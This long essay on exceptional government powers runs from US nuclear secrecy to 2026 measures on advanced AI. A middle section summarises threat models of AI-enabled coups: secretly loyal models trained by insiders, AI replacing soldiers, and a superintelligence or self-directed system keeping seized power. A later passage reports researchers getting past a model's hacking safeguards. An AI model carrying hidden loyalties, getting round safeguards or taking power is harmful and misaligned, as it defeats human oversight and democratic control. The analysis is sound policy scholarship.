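American control of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for exceptional powers over a transformative technology. The secrecy began voluntarily in 1940, when physicists in the United States agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that Germany would not read them. The army then took over the work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making, and spent about $2 billion that Congress had approved with only a few members knowing its purpose. In 1943, Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about one of the project's plants, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

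When the war ended, Congress partly restored normal government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But the Act also made wartime secrecy permanent. Normally, information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Under the Act, all information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel was what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it was secret from the moment it existed until the commission released it. The rule apparently covers even a weapon design that a private citizen works out alone. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 but kept the rule, which still applies.

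The commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety, and it used secrecy to protect its reputation as well as its weapons. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In a 1947 memo, the commission ordered officials to keep experiments on people secret if disclosure "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". It also assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger from fallout. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator.

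Secrecy also let officials exclude their critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, advised the commission in 1949 against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1954, a security board held a hearing on that advice and his past links with communists. The FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the documents used against him. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access to secrets, and the commission agreed by four to one. He could still speak freely, but he could no longer learn enough to challenge the government's claims. The US government cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

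The main test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to secrets, worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories. When the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish his article, the government asked a federal judge to block it. The judge agreed, writing that mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which would end everyone's right to free speech. This is Rawls's principle that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

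The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a limit on the army. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his permission. During the Cold War, the justification became speed, since Soviet missiles could arrive within about half an hour, leaving no time to consult Congress. That is a reasonable argument for letting a president retaliate alone, but the president may also start a nuclear war alone, when there might be weeks to consult. In 2016, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but it failed. Presidents have also hidden who holds the authority. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and the government did not release the documents until the 1990s.

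### Whether atomic secrecy was worth it

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed these decisions to guardians, the expert rulers whom Plato preferred to democracy. Experts could claim to know more than voters about missiles and radiation, but Dahl, like Starr, denied that this entitled them to decide how much risk a society should accept. Dahl didn't think voters were ready to take over immediately. He suggested that groups of citizens chosen by lot spend a year studying such questions and publish their conclusions.

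Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) and argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. In an ordinary war, a government has to persuade a legislature to declare war and many people to fight, and soldiers can refuse, whereas a nuclear war needs almost no one's consent. Her opponents can reply that Congress has knowingly paid for the weapons every year, and that no president has used one since 1945. The exception has also lasted for eighty years without spreading to elections or the courts, which is some comfort to people who fear that any exceptional power will end in tyranny.

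Defenders of secrecy say that it slowed the spread of the bomb, but other factors probably did more. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. Bomb fuel is hard to make, inspectors watch for it, and many countries renounced the bomb under a treaty or relied on American protection. Secret knowledge can still be valuable. Pakistan's programme began making faster progress after the engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands.

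Secrecy about the weapon's design achieved less. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, so perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly that long. The 1946 Act cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, but Britain still tested its own in 1952. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a workable design in under three years.

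A delay of a year or two could still be valuable, and hiding bomb designs from the public does fairly little harm to democracy. This does not justify hiding the plutonium injections or Eisenhower's orders to his commanders, since revealing either would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Defenders could say that an enemy might have exploited the details of Eisenhower's orders, but citizens could have known about the authority those orders gave commanders without knowing exactly when they would use it.

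### Why AI could make powers harder to reverse

Anyone who wants to keep power unlawfully has always needed many helpers. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to seize the parliament. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some soldiers and police hesitated. Enough legislators got into the building to vote the order down within hours, and Yoon later lost his office. If the soldiers had been machines that obeyed only him, the vote might have made no difference.

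*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal, and that loyalty could persist when other institutions adopted the model or used it to build new ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, write propaganda and attack computer networks. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. An exceptional power could help at every stage, for example by putting the best models under one office and hiding their capabilities from everyone else.

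A more pessimistic argument is that superintelligent AI would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it. Democracies survive because no single person or group can defeat all the others. Suppose a defence research agency builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme refuses to give it up. The president could send the army, but the AI could defeat it. Congress could pass a law but couldn't enforce it. Elections might continue, but only as long as the person controlling the AI allowed them. In this scenario the AI obeys that person perfectly, so solving the technical problem of control would not remove the danger.

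Critics answer that people in such positions usually hand over what they have built. Oppenheimer, for example, did not try to take over the country. The comparison is weak, since a bomb cannot watch or arrest anyone, but it shows that the character and habits of an institution matter. Critics also expect other officials to notice and intervene before an agency gains a decisive advantage. That is likely if progress takes years and the work is reasonably open, but much less likely if progress takes weeks and only a dozen people know about it.

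The danger would also be smaller if several organisations had AI systems of similar power, since the others could resist any one that tried to seize control. But more people would then have a system that could be used to make weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and governments to avoid making all military systems answer to one person. An AI soldier that refused an illegal order would restore part of the protection that human soldiers provide.

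If an AI trained to protect the constitution will not let anybody change its aims, its developers cannot correct a mistake in them. It might also entrench today's version of democracy by preventing later generations from improving it. It would be safer to train AI only to refuse a short list of acts, such as arresting legislators or stopping an election, and to leave everything else to people.

Plotters also have a selfish reason for caution. A commenter in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI system to seize power for them when they could not easily use other people to control it. A system with its own aims could then keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who was sure of controlling the system.

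### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to vote if it wants to keep a power. This worked for Britain's Coronavirus Act, but it has often failed for powers against terrorism. In 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed a temporary law that let the police hold suspects for up to a week without charge. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the law until a permanent one took effect in 2001. The US Congress put an expiry date of 2005 on 16 of the surveillance powers it granted after the 2001 attacks, then made 14 of them permanent. The other two lasted until 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension.

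One of those two was the power the government had used to collect phone records. Congress renewed it several times while most members knew little about the programme. It ended bulk collection only when the power was about to expire again, two years after the leak. The deadline forced Congress to decide, and because of the leak, members knew more about the programme when they did. An expiry date is therefore much more useful if the government has to publish, before legislators vote, how it has used the power.

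France shows how a government can let a state of emergency expire and still keep emergency powers. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended in 2017, just after a new law had written milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. This was more open than renewing the emergency indefinitely, and the new law gave judges a larger role in house searches, but the powers no longer depended on an emergency.

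### Renewal votes

How long an exceptional power lasts depends a great deal on who has to act for it to continue. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended four old emergencies, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. It lets each new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renews it, and requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end it. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, Congress has almost never held these votes, so the president can keep an emergency going by publishing a notice. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that when Congress's official record carried four such notices in November 2026, the House had met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds.

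Congress wanted the power to end an emergency by a simple majority. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. So Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution.

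The obvious remedy is to make emergencies end unless the legislature votes to continue them. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in 2024 would have ended each emergency after 30 days without such a vote, but the full House never voted on the bill. The legal scholars Braver and Somin also propose short time limits, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). But a president can veto such a reform too, and Diamond thinks Trump almost certainly would (*One Emergency After Another*, 2026).

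Pennsylvania's voters adopted this remedy in May 2021, when they changed the state constitution so that a governor's disaster emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency within weeks. In August, it let an emergency over opioid addiction lapse, although the governor wanted to keep it and many people were still dying of overdoses. The new rule made emergencies easier to end, but whether it ended the right ones is a matter of opinion. A legislature could likewise end emergency powers over AI while the danger remains, and rising majorities like Ackerman's would make that more likely.

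### Outside review

Peltz found that governments were less likely to abuse emergency powers where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the executive. This is only a correlation, and countries with good courts probably have other protections too. But individual cases support the finding. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed on most of the world after declaring the trade deficit an emergency. The Court did not have to decide whether there was an emergency, because the law he relied on did not authorise tariffs.

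American judges are much more reluctant to question a declaration itself. Diamond points out that some laws require only a declaration before a president may use them, which leaves a court little to review. He wants judges to examine the evidence more closely when a government has repeatedly acted in bad faith.

Reviewers also need protection from the people they review. The board that assessed the phone records programme had no power to stop it, but its report helped persuade Congress to do so. In January 2025, Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few to start new investigations. A body that reviewed secret AI programmes would need members whom the president could not dismiss at will and enough technical staff to test the government's claims.

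### Destroying the data

Ending a surveillance power does little good if the government keeps what it has collected. During the pandemic, Norway released an app that tracked people's movements and stored them centrally. The country's data protection authority objected in June 2020, and the health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Singapore's government promised to use its app's data only for tracing infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could have it too. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. Apple and Google avoided much of this problem by designing a system that kept the records on people's phones and deleted them after about two weeks.

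A government can delete data on a large scale if a court requires it. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not keep the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. By 2013, Britain had deleted about 1.7 million of these profiles. But outsiders can never be certain that no copy remains, so it is safer to collect less data than to rely on a promise to delete it later.

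Deleting personal data may not remove what an AI model has learned from it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission dealt with this problem by making the photo-storage company Everalbum destroy the facial-recognition software it had developed with its customers' pictures. A law ending a surveillance programme could likewise require the government to destroy any model it had trained on the data collected.

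### Compensation

The duty to compensate people they harm does less than it should to make governments careful, because they have usually paid so late that the officials responsible had nothing to fear. In 1990, Congress agreed to pay some of the people who had developed cancer after living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, which had begun in 1951. It did not extend compensation to those who had lived near the first atomic test, in New Mexico, until 2025.

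Payment can still make a government admit that it did wrong, which is the least it owes people who have a claim under the idea of dirty hands. In 1988, Congress apologised for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War and gave $20,000 to each survivor, about 82,000 people. By then Roosevelt, who had signed the order in 1942, had been dead for 43 years. A law granting exceptional powers over AI could instead require the agency using them to pay innocent people it harms within months, out of its own budget. No government seems to have tested this on a large scale, so it is unclear whether officials would use their powers more carefully or just work harder to hide their mistakes.

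## The tests applied to government measures on advanced AI

In 2026 the US government took two measures against Anthropic, and members of Congress proposed a law against the most advanced AI. For each of the three, we can ask which principle it sets aside, on what moral ground, what is at stake, whether a milder measure would do, who decided, how openly they did so, what unstated assumptions it rests on, and how long it would last.

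### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

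A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

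Selling an AI model is not a basic liberty, so a public recall with stated reasons would have been close to ordinary regulation. But Lutnick sent his order as a confidential letter, which became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited the laws he was using, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The secrecy and lack of explanation make the order an exception to the rule of law and to answerable power, like the secret withdrawal order considered at the start.

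The moral test is the easiest for the government to pass. Taking a product off sale for a few weeks does not require a supreme emergency. If the threshold for justification rises with the severity of the measure, a credible risk of serious cyberattacks would be enough. The dispute is about whether the risk was credible and whether the order reduced it.

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable had the same abilities behind its safeguards. If researchers could get past those safeguards to a small extent within days of the release, a hostile intelligence service might soon get much further. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, finds a factual basis in the public record for the fear that foreign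 military intelligence would exploit the models. When the government partly relaxed the order, a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had kept America ahead in AI while protecting its security.

The evidence about the particular technique is much weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. If a Chinese model can already do what officials feared Fable would do, withdrawing Fable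 removes almost none of that danger, and r in the break-even rule is close to zero.

The officials may have feared a larger breach that nobody had yet found. Suppose that leaving Fable on sale had a 2% chance per year, an invented figure, of enabling a disaster that scores 100. Over 18 days the chance would be about 0.1%, so even a perfect shutdown would prevent an expected loss of only 0.1. Most of the benefit would have to come from lasting improvements made during the shutdown. Anthropic made one such improvement, working with the government to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless requests.

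Anthropic could probably have built that filter while still selling Fable, perhaps with the model's computer security help limited to verified users. The government can reply that it first asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted such requests. That is a reason to compel the company to act, but not to choose the broadest measure available.

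The order was also poorly targeted, because it restricted only foreigners when an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique just as easily. Lutnick was using export law, which gave him no power over Americans. British judges objected to a similar mismatch when they ruled against detaining only foreign terrorism suspects. Lutnick also restricted people from every country, including allies, which his defenders could not explain by saying that foreign spies were the main worry.

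### Whether Lutnick had the authority

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, written by Congress, allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other, written by the Commerce Department, allows controls on items that foreign military intelligence might use. He therefore had some legal basis for acting.

But he was using the law in a new way. According to Mayer Brown, the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the software itself. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. The provision on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it to require a licence for every foreigner.

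Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, which concerns distillation. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own, so access might eventually give away the technology. The essay questions whether this is enough, because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the running version of a program as releasing its original code, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the code from that version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

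A court would have had little reason to defer to the government on the narrower question of what Fable could do, because anyone with access to the older models could have repeated Anthropic's tests.

The order failed the test of openness most clearly in how the government treated Anthropic. Officials had good reason to hide Amazon's technique from the public, since criminals could have copied it, but Anthropic needed the details to fix the problem. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

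The order relied on officials to recognise a dangerous model, with no agreed standard for how serious a breach of its safeguards had to be before the government would act. There was therefore no standard for when the government should stop, either. The withdrawal lasted only 18 days, which counts strongly in the government's favour. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was motivated by safety or hostility. A published standard would have made the motive easier to judge.

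### A voluntary framework that nobody may read

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. It did this at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. He makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes much of what Trump does. No single step amounts to licensing, he argues, but officials now influence which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat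 a request as an order. The executive order disclaims compulsory licensing, but Just Security points out that Trump could not have created it without a statute anyway.

However, a company may cooperate because it agrees with the government. OpenAI called the limit on GPT-5.6 a short-term step, and it had its own reasons to keep hackers away from a new model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the framework's voluntary nature as a possible weakness, because major developers could decline to take part. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the disclaimer as a real refusal to license AI, but adds that the classified test is exactly what a compulsory system would need.

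We can test whether a request is voluntary by looking at what happens to those who refuse. Anthropic is the only company known to have resisted one, and it soon lost its two best products. One case proves little, but other companies will be reluctant to find out what happens if they refuse. Even if officials never punish another company, companies must now plan for the possibility, which on Pettit's view of freedom is already a form of subjection.

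The administration finished the framework by early August and met more than ten AI companies on 4 August to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, that the framework left out models anyone can download, and that the White House had put no single official in charge. Leaving out downloadable models is a serious gap, and it means the government reviews the companies it can most easily pressure.

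Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the freedom-of-information law and sued on 1 September. The group wanted to know the rules, the companies taking part and the legal authority (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking for the same rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration then agreed with Protect Democracy on producing documents, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it withheld the key ones.

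In its letter of 30 October, the government said it could not release even part of any record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages. Another seven are a draft executive order, the only record the government identified as dealing with its legal authority. The other 46 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and also relied on exemptions for commercial secrets and confidential legal advice.

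Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of the organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool would help thieves, and a published threshold might show a rival what American testers can detect. But neither reason justifies withholding the whole framework. Officials could black out the threshold and publish what companies must do, what happens if they refuse, and who hears complaints. They have even less reason to hide the framework's legal basis, which a government may never conceal. Lawyers' drafts may deserve protection, but the government could state its legal position without releasing them. The judge in the lawsuit can read the records in private and decide whether the national security claims are valid.

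The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but argues that voters would have no way of finding out if they did.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within about a day, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems.

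The main law behind the designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. It lets the department exclude a supplier only after finding in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second law while it considered the company's challenge. The administration was still defending its position in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

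A government may choose its suppliers, so cancelling the contract would not have set aside any liberal principle. The designation also barred other military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Whether this was an exception to liberal principles depends largely on the motive. Officials who sincerely feared that Anthropic might disrupt military systems would have been using procurement law for roughly its intended purpose, but using it to punish the company for its opinions would have set aside free speech and the rule of law.

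The department has a serious moral argument that a commander should not have to ask a software company whether a lawful operation is acceptable, because citizens elect the people who command the armed forces. It would also be dangerous to rely on a supplier that could change or withdraw its model during a war. Supporters of the competition argument would add that rival states are unlikely to let their suppliers impose such conditions.

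These are good reasons to stop buying from Anthropic, but they do not explain why the department also needed the designation. It would no longer depend on Anthropic once the contract ended, and it found another supplier almost at once. The designation therefore seems to fail the third step of the proportionality test, which the statute repeats. The department could reply that other contractors' systems might still include Anthropic's models, but it could have asked those contractors to show that they had a replacement ready.

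The government's later behaviour makes the claim of danger harder to believe. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Bove reports that federal agencies were among those allowed to use it. Officials could argue that a supplier's conditions are easier for a bank or a power company to accept than for an army. But if they thought the company might sabotage military systems, they would also have had reason not to trust it to protect the electricity grid.

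Hegseth announced the designation publicly, and the two sides' disagreement was public knowledge, so the court could compare the reasons officials gave with the reasons the law allows. The department also assumed, without saying so, that whatever is lawful is acceptable, which Amodei rejects in his rule against domestic mass surveillance. The designation had no fixed end date, so the courts had to decide how long it would last.

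### Whether a company should set limits on the military

Anthropic's refusal also deserves scrutiny, because nobody elected Amodei. A company that decides how a democracy may defend itself seems to exercise unaccountable power of the kind liberals distrust. Anthropic could also change its limits if its management or finances changed. It was preparing to sell shares in 2026 and depended heavily on federal contracts, so it had reasons both to keep its reputation for caution and to give in to the government.

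Declining to supply something is very different from imposing a plan on other people. A doctor may refuse to take part in executions without governing the country's prisons. The department kept every power that Congress had given it, and it could buy from a competitor. The makers of Steingrüber and Baum's shopping assistant likewise coerced nobody as long as customers had a practical alternative. If Anthropic were the only company able to build a model good enough for some vital defensive task, its refusal would amount to a veto and would need a much better justification.

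Liberals also have a reason to welcome such refusals. If AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused an order, suppliers who can refuse make up for a little of the lost resistance. This protection is weak because another company will often agree, as OpenAI's quick contract suggests, though a contract can include its own limits.

The case for letting a company set limits is strongest when the company states them before anyone signs a contract, because the buyer can then go elsewhere. A company that hid a limit in its model, or switched the model off during an operation because it disliked the orders, would be making a military decision itself. The department would have good reason to call such a company a supply-chain risk.

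Anthropic was therefore entitled to refuse, but a democracy should not rely on companies to refuse. If Americans do not want their government to use AI for mass surveillance, Congress can forbid it regardless of which company supplies the AI. Companies would then make fewer decisions on the public's behalf.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In a Senate speech in early December, reported by *Newsweek*, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban.

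The bill would restrict AI far more than Lutnick's order did, but it is hard to find a liberal principle it sets aside. Congress would debate it in public and vote on it, companies could challenge it in court, and a later Congress could repeal it. The freedom to build and sell a particular kind of machine is not a basic liberty. A law can also ban something people already use without being an exception to liberal principles. In 1990, for example, Congress ordered a phase-out of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators all over the country contained them.

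Two kinds of provision could change this verdict. The first is a ban on publishing ideas about how certain AI systems might work. It would restrict speech, so its defenders would have to meet Rawls's far stricter conditions, whereas a ban on training or running those systems limits a dangerous activity, much like a ban on growing a pathogen. The second is a vague prohibition. If engineers cannot tell whether their system has a forbidden trait, they depend on the restraint of prosecutors, and the rule of law exists partly to prevent that dependence.

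The libertarian magazine *Reason* made a version of this second objection in November, arguing in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, companies could break the law by continuing to offer products that hundreds of millions of people use, and voters who thought they were supporting a ban on some future machine would lose the assistant on their phone. This is a strong objection to the drafting, because it would be unfair to win support for a much wider ban by calling it a ban on "superintelligence."

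Supporters can answer that a ban covering only finished superintelligence would come too late, because it might be impossible to enforce against such a system. The law has to stop developers earlier, at a point that a few existing systems may already have passed. This justifies listing precursors, but the list still has to be clear. Casar has also proposed a narrower target. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This would address much of *Reason*'s objection by leaving ordinary uses alone. But AI is already speeding up AI research, so legislators would still have to define how much AI assistance to allow.

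Since the bill is mostly ordinary legislation, its sponsors need not prove that catastrophe is near. Preventing harm to others is a sufficient moral ground, and Congress may act on a risk that experts dispute. Legislators should still ask whether the ban would work. American law cannot stop a laboratory in China, so the ban would remove less of the danger than its supporters hope unless other countries joined in. Compulsory testing of the kind Amodei proposes might remove much of the danger while denying people fewer of AI's benefits. Those who think nobody can yet test such systems reliably will reject that alternative, and a legislature is the right place to debate this.

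Sanders spoke of an emergency in asking for a law, and as a senator he cannot declare a national emergency himself. His language still sounds more like a demand for exceptional powers than the bill does. A president who declared an emergency could gain powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, which is what Frazier warned about.

The bill's less obvious assumptions are about what happens after it passes. Officials in the new department would have to decide which systems have the forbidden traits, and they would have little reason to end the pause. Congress could guard against an unnecessarily long pause by stating what evidence would end it and requiring a vote to continue it.

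### Openness and authority in the three cases

The table gives a verdict on each test. "Not public" marks information that the government has withheld or has not published.

| Test | Export order and framework | Pentagon designation | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle set aside | Rule of law and answerable power | Free speech and rule of law, if the aim was to punish | None in the main; vague wording or limits on publishing could change this |
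| Moral ground | Enough, if the danger was real | Enough to end the contract, not to go further | Preventing harm to others |
| Stakes | Serious in general, slight for the reported technique. **Not public:** the government's own assessment | Reliance on a supplier that sets conditions | Very large, with disputed odds |
| Milder measure | Block the technique | End the contract | Compulsory testing, though Congress may reasonably disagree |
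| Authority | Doubtful for the order. **Not public:** the legal basis of the framework | A law about sabotage; early rulings went both ways | Congress |
| Openness | Fails. **Not public:** the framework, the threshold and the partners | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Unstated assumptions | Officials will recognise danger; foreigners count for less | Whatever is lawful is acceptable | Other countries will stop too |
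| End | Order lifted after 18 days. **Not public:** whether the framework expires | No fixed date | When Congress changes the law |

Of the three measures, the bill is the harshest but best respects liberal principles. It could end a whole line of research, while Lutnick's order took two products away for less than three weeks. But anyone can read the bill and try to defeat it, and the public could not read the order for the first four days.

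A measure can be announced openly and still be wrong. In the Pentagon case, Hegseth said publicly what he was doing, and he may still have broken the law. But his openness gave the company something definite to challenge and the judge something definite to review. With the framework, Protect Democracy had to go to court just to ask what the rules were.

In both disputes with Anthropic, officials used a law that Congress had written for another purpose. They can fairly say that Congress had given them nothing better. In June 2026 no statute let the government briefly halt a dangerous AI model while experts examined it, and an official who believed that a model was about to help foreign hackers would not have wanted to wait for Congress to pass one. Stretching an old law becomes harder to excuse each time officials do it, and much harder once Congress has had time to act.

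Anthropic and some of the administration's strongest critics agree that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule a restriction. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June, but he would then have had to show his evidence to Anthropic and to a judge. The judge could have asked why an older model that did the same thing was still on sale.
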